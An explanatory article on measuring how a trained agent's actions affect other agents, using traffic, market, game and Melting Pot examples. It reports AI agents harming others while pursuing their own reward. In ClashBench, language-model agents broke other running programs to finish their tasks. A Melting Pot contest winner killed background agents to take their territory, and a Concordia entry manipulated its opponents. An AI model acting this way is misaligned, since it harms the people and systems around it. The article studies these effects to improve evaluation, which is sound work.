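# Measuring whether a trained agent harms the other agents in its environment

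## What an agent's score leaves out, and how harm to others is defined

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act in ways that collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Developers usually judge the trained agent by that same reward, averaged over test runs. An agent can raise this score by taking road space, customers or shared resources from other agents in its environment, and the score does not measure the effect on them. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning that one party's activity changes what another obtains and no price or penalty brings the effect back to the party that caused it. To measure externalities, evaluators record how the other agents fare and compare this with a run in which something else replaces the trained agent. The methods come from economics, multi-agent learning and the statistics of experiments, and they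 are not settled. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) treats the measurement of social harm among learning agents as an open problem and offers only a partial answer.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulates traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles each making one trip a day. For 300 simulated days, modelled human drivers learned which of four routes suited them. Self-driving cars then replaced 40% of the drivers and learned routes to minimise only their own travel time. In the 100 test days after training, the self-driving cars took on average 3.74% less time than the drivers they had replaced, while the remaining human drivers took 1.66% more. Averaged over all vehicles, travel times improved by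 0.50%. Measuring only the cars' reward, or only the average travel time of all vehicles, would therefore have missed the harm to the remaining human drivers.

Language-model agents on ordinary computers show the same pattern. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClashBench*, gave such agents tasks that needed a resource that another running program was already using, such as disk space, a network port or graphics card memory. One automatic check tested whether the agent finished its task, and another tested whether the other program still worked. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task and the other program failed. The first check alone would have counted all of these runs as successes.

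### Policies, returns and games with many players

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it has observed so far, and this rule may involve chance. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step, and its return is the total reward it can expect over a whole run.

The usual mathematical model of several agents in one environment is the many-player Markov game. At every step, each player sees part of the environment's state and picks an action. The state and all the players' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the environment reached its present state. Each player then receives its own reward. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) define their test environments this way in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*.

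In such a game, the return of player *j* depends on every player's policy, so changing one policy may change every player's return. The focal policy is the trained policy whose effect on others is in question. The co-residents are the other agents in the same environment. The reference policy is whatever replaces the focal policy in the comparison run. It can be a fixed rule, a random policy, a policy that does nothing, or an empty position.

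### The externality and the private difference

Write R_j for the total reward of co-resident *j* in a run and E for the average over chance. The externality on *j* is

E[R_j | focal policy] − E[R_j | reference policy].

A negative value means harm. The private difference is the same subtraction for the position that changes hands: the focal policy's own score minus the score of the reference policy in that position. (If the position stands empty in the comparison run, its score there is zero.) Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, use these two quantities for a simulated market in which language models run eight competing companies, and they add a third, the change in the total score of all the companies. The three obey an identity:

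private difference + sum of the externalities = change in the total.

In both runs, the total score is the score of the changed position plus the scores of the co-residents. The change in the total therefore equals the change in that position's score plus the change in the co-residents' combined score, however the agents interact.

Suppose that the focal policy earns 10 where the reference policy earns 6, and that each of seven co-residents earns 4 instead of 5.

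| | With the focal policy | With the reference policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position that changes hands | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Each of seven co-residents | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| All seven co-residents | 28 | 35 | −7 |
| Total | 38 | 41 | −3 |

The trained agent scores two-thirds higher than its predecessor, but the group is worse off. If each co-resident had lost only half a point, the total externality would have been −3.5 and the group's total would have risen by 0.5, with all seven still harmed. The total can therefore rise even when an agent harms others. This happened in Ingolstadt, where 40% of the vehicles gained 3.74% and 60% lost 1.66%, for an overall gain of 0.50%.

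Payoffs from a game between language models are close to the numbers in the table. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. When the chance of catastrophe was one half, six copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 earned an average of 18.75 each. When GPT-5.6 Luna replaced one copy, it earned 21.40 and the five remaining copies averaged 17.38. The private difference is +2.65. The externality is −1.37 on each co-resident and −6.85 on the five together, so the six players' total payoff fell by 4.20.

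### Why falling scores prove little by themselves

The comparison run is needed because the co-residents' scores can fall after the focal policy arrives for reasons unrelated to it. If the seven co-residents in the table live off a stock that is running out, they may drop from 5 to 4 whoever holds the eighth position, and then the externality is zero. A run of bad luck can also lower their scores. In the market of Yan and colleagues, 145 of 216 company results were losses, so a rival's loss there is the usual outcome and does not by itself show that another company caused it.

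The other agents' earnings also depend on their own conduct. In the pool game, groups made up entirely of the model Qwen3-235B reached the target in only 2% of games, mostly because nearly all of them stopped contributing in the last round. With the chance of catastrophe at one half, they earned 10.79 each, where 20 was attainable. When Claude Haiku took one of the seats, the other five earned 13.82 each, so its presence gained each of them about three units. Measuring that gain requires the comparison with the all-Qwen groups, because the mixed games alone show only five agents doing badly beside a newcomer.

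A before-and-after comparison can still be sound if nothing else changes in between. Psarou and colleagues kept the number of trips, the departure times and the available routes constant, and they stopped the human drivers' learning on the day the self-driving cars arrived, so little except the new cars could lengthen the human trips. They also ran the with-and-without comparison directly. They replayed a simulated day with one self-driving car removed and every other vehicle on the same route as before, then added up the differences in the others' travel times. A positive sum means that the car lengthened the others' trips in total. When they subtracted a tenth of this sum from each car's reward, the human drivers' loss shrank from 1.66% to 1.06%, and the self-driving cars did no worse. This required about four million additional simulation runs.

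### Matched seeds

Even with a comparison run, chance remains a problem because the two runs may differ in luck as well as in policy. In a simulation, chance events come from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. An evaluator can partly correct for luck by giving both runs the same seed, called a matched seed, so that they face the same chance events as far as possible.

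The gain follows from a standard formula. Let X be a co-resident's score in the run with the focal policy and Y its score in the run with the reference policy. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y),

where the variance, Var, is the square of the standard deviation and the covariance, Cov, is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Suppose both standard deviations are 10. With unrelated seeds the covariance is zero, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 = 200, and its standard deviation is 14.1. If matched seeds produce a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 90, the variance is 200 − 180 = 20, and the standard deviation is 4.5. An externality of −1 is hard to see against either figure in a single pair of runs. To bring the standard error of the average down to 0.5, an evaluator needs 800 unrelated pairs but only 80 matched ones.

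Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found such correlations to be between 0.68 and 0.99 in a simulated economy of 100 households, run with and without a basic income. When the two variances are about equal, matching multiplies the effective number of runs by 1/(1 − correlation), which is ten at 0.9 and about three at 0.68. In one comparison of 44 runs, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, by an estimated 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with matched seeds. Treating the same runs as independent widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes both a fall and a rise in inequality. If the luck that helps co-residents under one policy hurts them under the other, the correlation is negative and matched runs give a noisier comparison than unrelated ones.

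The definition says "as far as possible" because many simulators take all their random numbers from a single sequence, in the order the program asks for them. Once the focal policy does something the reference policy did not, the program may ask for one number more or fewer, and every later event then gets a different number. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a vaccine that has no effect. Checking whether the vaccine worked uses a random number for each recipient, which changes the rest of the simulated epidemic. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), paired runs quickly lose their covariance after the first such difference.

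Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each random number from the seed and a permanent label for the event, such as "agent 3 meets agent 8 on day 40", so that the order of the requests no longer matters. Without this change, the average over many seeds is still correct, but it is less precise, and the evaluator cannot treat a single pair of runs as two versions of the same world.

### Four choices in every design

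Anyone who measures an externality has to choose a reference policy and an outcome to record, and decide whether the other agents may adapt and how many runs to make. Each choice can change the result.

The choice of reference can reverse the sign of the externality. The co-residents in the table each earn 4 beside the focal policy and 5 beside the reference policy. Suppose they would earn 6 beside an empty position and 3 beside a random policy that wastes the common stock. The externality on each is then −1, −2 or +1, depending on the reference, and all three figures are correct. Ng and colleagues discuss a rule from auction theory, the Clarke pivot payment, which takes the agent's absence as the reference. An agent pays the best result the others could have reached without it, minus what they get with it. If two bidders value an object at 10 and 7, the winner pays 7, the value the other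 bidder loses. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) instead compares an agent's action with the one that would be best for all the agents together, so by its measure an agent can at most be harmless, never beneficial. The right reference depends on the question, and tests of side effects in small grid worlds show how much the choice matters.

The outcome used to measure harm may be a travel time, a payoff, or whether a program still runs. Leibo and colleagues proposed recording the average return of the other agents, but an average can hide which of them lose. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated traffic in the Hungarian town of Csömör and found that the effect on human drivers varied greatly with their origin and destination. Some lost time, while others noticed no change or gained time.

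The effect an evaluator measures depends on whether the other agents can adapt. In Ingolstadt, the human drivers kept their old habits throughout. In Csömör, Akman and colleagues froze the remaining humans' habits while the self-driving cars trained, then let the humans learn again. At the end, the selfish cars had gained 4.57% and the humans had lost 0.70%. The humans lost less than in Ingolstadt, but the town, the learning method and the share of self-driving cars also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that adaptation reduced the loss. Adaptation also doesn't always reduce harm. When the same researchers rewarded the cars for delaying humans, the cars delayed them more effectively once the humans had begun to react.

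The number of runs limits what any of these comparisons can show. Psarou and colleagues repeated the Ingolstadt experiment three times. Across the repetitions, the human drivers' loss averaged 1.66% with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the overall gain averaged 0.50% with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the harm is much better established than the benefit. The pool game result is less secure, because Huynh and colleagues played only ten games with GPT-5.6 Luna in the sixth seat. When the risk of catastrophe is 50%, each player loses about nine units in a game that misses the target. One such game therefore lowers a ten-game average by about 0.9, which is most of the 1.37 that the Claude Haiku players lost. At catastrophe risks of 10% and 90%, they lost only 0.57 and 0.25 each from the same replacement, and the total rose slightly.

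## Melting Pot: test populations whose returns can be recorded

Melting Pot is a collection of multi-player computer games for testing how trained agents behave among agents they have never met. Leibo and colleagues built it at DeepMind in 2021, with 21 games and over 80 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged it to over 50 games and over 250 tests, and added games in which the players have different roles. Nearly every test contains agents other than the ones being tested, and the simulator computes a reward for each of them. These rewards are the data needed to look for harm, but the main score leaves them out.

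### How a test works

Leibo and colleagues define a scenario as a substrate plus a background population. The substrate is the physical part of a game, such as the map, the objects and the rules of movement. The background population is the set of co-residents, the agents already in the game. The agents under test form the focal population. Developers may train them on the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population, so a scenario tests whether they can cope with unfamiliar agents on a familiar substrate.

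Most of the background agents, called bots, are also trained with reinforcement learning. A designer decides how a bot should behave, rewards it in training for events associated with that behaviour, and checks the result in 10 to 30 runs with other bots. Short scripts can then combine several learned behaviours. In the game Clean Up, for example, players pick berries that stop growing when a river gets too dirty, and one bot cleans the river only when other players are cleaning. Such a bot reacts to the focal players within a run, but neither side learns during a test, so the results can't show how the other agents would adjust over many encounters.

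To write down the score, number the players from 1 to N, and let c_i be 1 if player *i* is focal and 0 if it is a background player. With *m* focal players,

focal per-capita return = (1/m) × [c_1 E(R_1) + c_2 E(R_2) + … + c_N E(R_N)].

The formula multiplies each background player's return by zero and divides by the number of focal players. Suppose two focal players earn 10 and 8 and six background players earn 3 each. The score is (10 + 8)/2 = 9, and it would still be 9 if the background players earned nothing. Replacing c_i with 1 − c_i and *m* with the number of background players gives the background per-capita return, which falls from 3 to 0 in this example.

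### Resident, visitor and universalization modes

Leibo and colleagues explain their test modes with the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars or will soon make up most of the traffic. The proportion may also change from day to day. In visitor mode, background players outnumber focal players, and the focal players often have to pick up the background players' conventions. In resident mode, focal players are the majority, and the test is usually whether their way of cooperating still works when a few background players are present. In universalization mode, copies of a single focal policy fill every position, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

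Universalization mode has no background players, so it can't measure an externality on them. It does reveal policies that rely on others to do a different job. In one chemistry game, agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE did well in the other scenarios but badly among copies of themselves, because some had learned specialised roles.

Harm also depends on the proportion of focal players. In *Melting Pot Contest*, a report on a competition that used the suite, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out that one agent that takes too much of a shared resource may do no damage in a large group, while many such agents can be disastrous. When several focal players enter together, a fall in the background return measures their joint effect. To isolate one agent's effect, an evaluator has to change the agent in one position and keep the others the same, as Yan and colleagues do in their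 simulated market.

### Background return and equality

Leibo and colleagues chose the focal return as the main score because it allows clear comparisons between learning algorithms. For agents that may have practical uses, they proposed two secondary metrics from the same test runs. The first is the background per-capita return. If it drops when the focal population arrives, the agents might also harm people in the real world. The second is inequality among the background players, which indicates whether they share the benefit or harm fairly.

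They measure equality as one minus the Gini coefficient of the background players' positive returns. Write *n* for the number of background players and r_i⁺ for player *i*'s return, with any negative return set to zero. Then

Q = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |r_i⁺ − r_j⁺|) / (2n Σ_i r_i⁺).

Equal returns give Q = 1. The paper gives Q as 0 when only one player earns anything, but the formula yields 1/n, which is close to 0 only in large groups. Setting negative returns to zero is a more serious problem for measuring harm, because it hides losses. Four background players who earn 5, 5, 0 and 0 have Q = 0.5. If the last two each lose 10 instead, Q is still 0.5, although the average return has dropped from 2.5 to −2.5. Q also doesn't change if everybody loses the same share of their earnings, so it is only informative alongside the background return.

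In an appendix, Leibo and colleagues used both metrics to compare selfish agents with "prosocial" ones, which share their rewards with each other during training. On average, the background players earned more beside the prosocial agents, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task and made poor partners. Equality usually did not fall. In a version of the game of chicken, however, prosocial agents greatly raised the background return but made it slightly less equal, probably because not every background player could find a cooperative agent to partner with or exploit.

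Exploitation may account for part of the benefit elsewhere too. In two coordination games, some prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, and bots that defected could exploit them. A high background return can therefore mean that the focal agents are good partners or that they are easy to exploit. Some background populations also consist of aggressors or of players who always defect, and an agent will lower their returns merely by refusing to be exploited.

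The appendix leaves out resident-mode scenarios because they contain too few background players for a reliable average. It therefore has no results for the background players when the self-driving cars are the majority.

### The missing reference population

Whether the focal population lowers the background return depends on the comparison run, and neither Melting Pot paper specifies one. The focal positions in that run could hold random agents, an older trained population, or more bots from the background population, or they could be empty.

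The consequences are easy to calculate for Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which sixteen players share 348 berry plants of three colours. Agapiou and colleagues give the ripening rule: at each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. If there are *g* green, *r* red and *b* blue plants, all unripe, the expected number that ripen in a step is

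0.000005 × (g² + r² + b²).

A berry field of one colour is three times as productive as an evenly mixed one. In one visitor scenario, twelve bots plant green berries, but red berries are worth twice as much to the four focal players.

Suppose the focal players turn 100 plants red and the other 248 are green. About 715 berries then ripen during the 2,000 steps of a run. If the players eat the berries as soon as they ripen and share them equally, and each berry counts as one point, every background player gets 45 points. The table compares this score with three possible references under the same assumptions. The plant numbers are invented.

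| In the four focal positions | Green / red / blue plants | Berries that ripen | Each background player gets | Externality of the focal population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal population | 248 / 100 / 0 | 715 | 45 | |
| Four more green-planting bots | 348 / 0 / 0 | 1,211 | 76 | −31 |
| Nobody | 348 / 0 / 0 | 1,211 | 101 | −56 |
| Four random agents | 148 / 100 / 100 | 419 | 26 | +19 |

The same background return of 45 is a loss of 31 compared with more bots and a gain of 19 compared with random agents. The loss is largest compared with empty positions, because the focal players slow the ripening and also eat a quarter of the berries.

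The published background scores don't show whether agents harmed the bots, because Leibo and colleagues rescaled them so that the worst population in each comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the returns in the example ranged from 26 to 76, a return of 45 would appear as 0.38, which doesn't indicate where harm begins. The scores can still be used to compare populations. When bots earn more beside prosocial agents than beside selfish ones, the prosocial agents have a positive externality relative to the selfish agents. Determining whether the selfish agents harmed the bots requires another reference.

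A random agent's effect on others varies from game to game, so it is an unreliable zero point, although the suite already uses one as a rough lower bound for focal scores. In one set of cooking scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues found that the random agent scored higher than every trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of competent bots while the trained agents interfered with them. Using a random agent there is close to leaving the position empty, but in the berry field a random agent does damage.

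### Why the total return is not enough

Agapiou and colleagues reject the sum of all players' returns as a general measure, although it includes everyone and needs no division into focal and background players. Some of the games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always another's loss, so the total is zero whatever the agents do.

If the focal agent wins 20 points in a two-player game of rock, paper, scissors, its opponent loses 20. If a weak reference policy replaces the focal agent and loses 20 points, the opponent wins 20. The private difference is +40 and the externality is −40, but the two players' total is zero in both runs, so the total doesn't show how much a policy takes from its opponent.

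Leibo and colleagues also left zero-sum games out of their background analysis, on the grounds that the effect on the background players is negative by definition. Strictly, the sign of the effect depends on the reference. The total return doesn't change, so the externalities must add up to minus the private difference, and a focal agent that plays worse than the reference benefits its opponents. The background return therefore adds little to the focal score, though with several opponents it can show which of them bear the loss.

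In the other games the total does vary, but it can rise while the co-residents lose, as it did in the Ingolstadt traffic simulation.

### What the Melting Pot contest reported

Trivedi and colleagues ran a public contest on four of the games in 2023. It had over 600 participants, and 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which consisted of 80 runs of each of 51 unseen scenarios. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they defined as the sum of all players' returns. But they ranked the teams only by focal per-capita return. They expected this to be enough because they had chosen scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals while promoting welfare.

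After the ranking, they examined the background returns of the top twelve teams and published them for each game. Teams with high focal returns often had low background returns. The problem was worst among entries that followed hand-written rules, including the winner. In a game about claiming territory, the winning agents began with a fixed series of movements. If a neighbour did not make these movements, they treated it as a background player. They then attacked background players within reach and took over their walls. A video of one contest run shows two focal agents killing the only background agent and then dividing the territory. Since the focal agents were in the majority, this was a resident-mode scenario, a kind the 2021 appendix had left out.

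All teams in the contest faced the same scenarios, so a lower background return means that the bots fared worse with that team than with another. But the report doesn't compare the teams with a run in which more bots fill the focal positions, a limitation the earlier figures share. It therefore doesn't show how many of the twelve teams left the bots worse off than they would have been among themselves. The killing is clearer evidence of harm, because a dead agent earns nothing more in that run.

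Trivedi and colleagues concluded that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged such behaviour better than the single score did, and recommended studying the background return in future work. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest but again used only the normalised focal score. They estimated each entry's abilities from its results on scenarios with different demands, and found that the top entries were more likely to score well on scenarios that required no prosocial abilities. This fits the organisers' observations, but it is evidence about the focal agents' skills and doesn't measure what happened to the bots.

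Other papers that use the suite have focused on different outcomes. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tested a language-model agent against bots in 30 scenarios and measured the agent's own reward. *CoDreamer* (2024) left out the test scenarios, so its experiments had no background population, and it gave every agent the sum of all agents' rewards. In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), the key Melting Pot metrics measure how consistently agents act out their assigned personalities.

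### What the Concordia contest reported

The successor contest, in 2024, applied the same ideas to language models. It used Concordia, a program in which agents act by writing text and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. There were five kinds of scenario, including merchants haggling over fruit and workers deciding whether to strike. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* page again included social welfare in its definition of cooperative intelligence, and again announced that entries would be ranked by their average returns.

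*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 25 teams, whose agents all ran on Gemma 2. The evaluation used resident and visitor scenarios, as in Melting Pot. According to the paper, the game master computes scores for the co-players as well as for the agent under test, but the paper publishes results only for the agents under test: rankings, an average score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates of each agent's abilities. A language model also rated the fairness and empathy of the agents' conduct, but those ratings don't show how the co-players fared.

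The argument for relying on focal scores is that an agent does well in the contest's situations if and only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. If that is true, a high focal score implies that others gained too. This condition is stronger than the one in the Melting Pot contest, where agents could prosper with or without cooperation. But it did not always hold. Smith and colleagues deliberately included some uncooperative populations in the final tests, and they acknowledge that the test scenarios offered opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. One team described its entry as an adversarial agent that manipulated its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering what they had said. Without the co-players' scores, readers can't tell whether this harmed the opponents.

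The contest already had a usable reference policy, a baseline called the rational agent. Smith and colleagues compared every entry with it and found that only five did significantly better. That comparison estimates the private difference, and repeating it with the co-players' scores would have estimated the externality.

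## A market maker in a simulated exchange: outcomes with and without the newcomer

*Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wah, Wright and Wellman, 2017) compares a simulated stock exchange with and without a newcomer, so the reference is the exchange with the newcomer's position left empty. The newcomer was a market maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell a share and earns the difference between its two prices. The co-residents were 25 or 66 ordinary investors. The market maker followed simple rules with adjustable settings instead of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the method doesn't depend on where the newcomer's strategy comes from.

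Traders on this exchange submit limit orders, which are offers to buy at or below a stated price or to sell at or above one. If a compatible order is already waiting, the two trade immediately at the waiting order's price. Otherwise, the new order joins the list of waiting orders, called the order book. The spread is the gap between the lowest sell price and the highest buy price in the book. Surplus is what a trader gains from a trade. A buyer's surplus is the share's value to the buyer minus the price, and a seller's is the price minus the share's value to the seller. The price cancels when the two are added, so the total surplus from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's.

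### An example with four traders

Wah and colleagues use four traders to show how a market maker can help or harm investors. Suppose the traders arrive in this order, each offering exactly the price at which they value a share: a buyer at 10, a seller at 8, a buyer at 6 and a seller at 4. The buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 8, and the buyer at 6 trades with the seller at 4. Each trade yields a surplus of 2, for a total of 4. A single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 4 would have yielded 6, the highest possible surplus. The order of arrival therefore reduced the surplus by Δ = 8 − 6 = 2, the difference between the values of the other seller and buyer.

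A market maker then joins the exchange and always offers to buy at 6.5 and sell at 7.5, a spread of δ = 1. The buyer at 10 buys from it at 7.5, and the seller at 4 sells to it at 6.5. The other two investors don't trade, because its prices are worse than their valuations. The total surplus is now 6, of which the investors get 5 and the market maker gets 1. As long as both its prices lie between 6 and 8, the total is 6 whatever order the investors arrive in.

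Without a market maker, 8 of the 24 possible orders of arrival lead to the best outcome, and the other 16 fall short of it by Δ. If all orders are equally likely, the investors can expect 6 − ⅔Δ = 4.67 on their own and 6 − δ with the market maker. They gain on average only if δ < ⅔Δ, which is 1.33 here.

| | No market maker, random arrival | Spread 1 | Spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' surplus | 4.67 | 5 | 4.5 |
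| Market maker's profit | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.67 | 6 | 6 |

With a spread of 1.5, the private difference is +1.5 and the externalities add up to −0.17. The total rises by 1.33 although the investors as a group lose.

Individual investors can lose even when the group gains. In the arrival order described above, the seller at 8 earned 2 by selling to a buyer already waiting with an offer of 10. With the market maker present, this seller earns nothing. The buyer at 10 gains 2.5 and the seller at 4 gains 0.5, so the group is ahead by 1. Wah and colleagues report results for the investors' combined surplus, so losses like this seller's don't show up in them.

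### The simulated exchange

In the full simulation, the investors trade one stock whose common value drifts randomly around 100,000. Each investor also has a private value for each unit, which falls as the investor acquires more. Investors arrive at random times. On each arrival, a coin flip decides whether the investor buys or sells, and the investor places an order for one unit, which replaces any earlier order still waiting. At the end of the run, each unit is worth its final common value plus the holder's private value.

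Each investor estimates what the unit will be worth to it and demands a random surplus by bidding below that estimate or asking above it. The 13 investor strategies differ in the range of this surplus and in how readily the investor accepts an existing offer. The market maker has no private value. It estimates the final common value and places 100 buy orders below the estimate and 100 sell orders above it. Its seven strategies differ in the gap between the two innermost orders, from 64 to 1,024, and in the spacing of the rest.

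Wah and colleagues built 30 environments, which differ in the number of investors, the length of a run, how often investors return, how much the common value fluctuates and how much private values vary. A1 means settings A with a run of 1,000 time steps, and A24 means the same settings with 24,000 steps. In all 30 environments, the market maker returns about every 200 steps. Under settings A, an investor returns only about every 2,000 steps, so in A1 the average investor arrives once every two runs. Under settings B and C, investors return as often as the market maker.

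### How the simulation finds an equilibrium

Investors may want different markups once they can trade with a market maker, so Wah and colleagues compared the markets with and without one after all traders had adjusted their strategies. In each market they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no trader could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. The game is too complicated to solve algebraically, so they searched by simulation, a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis.

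The search compares profiles, each of which specifies how many traders use each strategy. Estimating what each strategy earns in a given profile takes at least 20,000 runs. With 25 investors and 13 strategies, there are about 1.9 billion profiles, so Wah and colleagues approximated the market by a game with five players. To estimate one investor's payoff, they let one player represent that investor and each of the other four represent six investors who all use the same strategy. This reduces the number of profiles to 6,188, or to 56 if the search is limited to four strategies.

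They first simulated profiles in which all investors use the same strategy, then profiles in which one player switches strategy. Once they had covered every profile for a small set of strategies, they computed the equilibria of the game limited to those strategies. In these equilibria, players often mix strategies. For example, in environment B12 with 25 investors and no market maker, each investor demands a markup between 250 and 500 with probability 0.525, and otherwise one between 500 and 1,000.

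An equilibrium of the small game is only a candidate, because a strategy outside the set might do better. Wah and colleagues tested every switch to an outside strategy. If one did better, they rejected the candidate, added the better strategy to the set and continued. If none did, they confirmed the equilibrium for the full list of strategies. They stopped when they had confirmed at least one equilibrium and rejected every other candidate with up to three investor strategies. They then drew 2,500 profiles from each equilibrium mixture, ran each one 25 to 100 times, and recorded the investors' surplus. They did this separately for the markets with and without the market maker.

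### Which investors gained and which lost

A single market maker made a profit in every environment. Total welfare, the investors' surplus plus this profit, rose in all but four environments. In those four, all with 66 investors, some comparisons of equilibria showed a small fall. The effect on investors varied much more. Several environments have more than one equilibrium, so the table gives ranges, with the change running from the least favourable comparison to the most favourable.

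| Environment | Investors' surplus, no market maker | With one market maker | Change | Market maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 25 investors | 1,041 to 1,351 | 1,593 to 1,596 | +242 to +555 | 285 to 320 |
| B12, 25 investors | 14,256 | 14,161 to 14,600 | −95 to +344 | 341 to 828 |
| A24, 66 investors | 41,563 to 42,413 | 38,817 to 39,367 | −3,596 to −2,196 | 3,668 to 4,249 |

In A1, investors have little time and few partners, and the market maker gives them someone to trade with. In A24, the 66 investors have enough time to find most of the worthwhile trades themselves. The market maker still increases the total, but it takes more in profit than it adds. Wah and colleagues suggest that investors may lose because the market maker visits more often and so has fresher information about the common value.

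In nine of the 18 environments with 25 investors, the investors gained in every comparison. They gained in some comparisons in another seven and lost in the remaining two. With 66 investors, gains and losses were both common.

Competition between market makers gave a clearer result. Wah and colleagues tested two market makers in seven environments, and four market makers in two of those environments, always with 25 investors. In every case, the investors earned more than with one market maker or none. In A1, their surplus rose to between 1,835 and 2,062 with two market makers. The two offered narrower spreads and together earned only 10 to 216. But none of the seven environments was one where a single market maker had harmed investors in every comparison, so the simulations don't show whether competition would have reversed the losses in A24.

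With one market maker in A24, the 66 investors lost between 5% and 8% of their surplus, even though two common indicators of a healthy market improved. The spread was narrower and investors' orders were filled sooner. Wah and colleagues conclude that such indicators can't replace directly measuring what investors gain.

### What equilibrium comparison adds and costs

Comparing equilibria measures the market maker's total effect on the investors' surplus, including the effect of everyone's adaptation. The investors adapted by lowering the markups they demanded. In A1 with 25 investors, the average markup was between 371 and 750 without a market maker and between 115 and 164 with one. Wah and colleagues attribute this to the protection a market maker offers. An investor whose order may wait a long time risks trading with someone who has newer information, and demands more surplus to cover that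 risk. If the evaluators had kept the old markups, they would have measured the market maker's effect on investors who were still guarding against a risk that had shrunk.

The disadvantage is that one market can have several equilibria, and the simulation doesn't determine which one real traders would reach. In B12, the investors lose 95 in one equilibrium with the market maker and gain 344 in another. In A1, the two equilibria without a market maker are 310 apart, which is more than the smallest estimate of the market maker's benefit. These ranges don't come from chance, so extra runs or matched seeds would not narrow them.

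An equilibrium also depends on which strategies are on the list. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wright, 2016) tested equilibria from an earlier version of the market-maker study by training one trader while the others kept to their equilibrium strategies. The learning methods could improve on profiles that were not equilibria, but against the equilibria their payoffs levelled off at or near the equilibrium payoff. This suggested that the short list had left out little of value.

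In *A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mascioli, Gu and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt the simulator and used a stronger learning method to train a neural network over three million runs beside 24 investors with equilibrium strategies. The network earned 8%, 12% and 11% more than the equilibrium strategy in three environments. One trader's gain may come at the expense of others, so the investors' combined surplus need not change by as much. But in B12 the market maker's whole effect is between −0.7% and +2.4%, and an effect that small could change sign if investors had better strategies to choose from.

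### A placebo newcomer

Adding a market maker gives the market another participant and introduces that participant's strategy. Comparing runs with and without the newcomer measures the combined effect. To separate the two, an evaluator can add a third run in which the newcomer takes part but doesn't follow the suspect strategy, much as a drug trial uses a placebo to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of being treated at all.

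*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) makes such a comparison in a market with 40 investors and one market maker, here the possible victim. The market maker shifts its prices according to whether the order book contains more buy or sell orders, so a newcomer can mislead it by placing small orders. Miot's adversarial agent can't see this rule. Instead, it uses a statistical model that predicts the next price movement from the order book. The agent works out which small changes to the order book would make the prediction wrong, and places one-unit orders accordingly. Miot also tested a noisy agent, which works the same way except that it chooses at random whether each order is to buy or to sell.

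Each of the three set-ups ran 5,000 times. Without a newcomer, the market maker earned 177,000 on average. Its profit fell to 71% of that figure beside the noisy agent and to 67% beside the adversarial agent. The adversary's effect can therefore be split into two parts:

(adversary − nobody) = (noisy agent − nobody) + (adversary − noisy agent)

−33 points = −29 points − 4 points.

Comparing the adversary only with an empty position would have attributed a loss of about 58,000 to its strategy. The noisy agent's random orders of the same kind cause about 51,000 of that loss, and the adversary's careful choice of orders adds only about 7,000. The split depends on the statistic used. Median profit fell by 5% with the noisy agent and by 8% with the adversary, so the choice of orders accounts for more than a third of the drop in the median. At the upper quartile, the two newcomers reduced profit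 equally.

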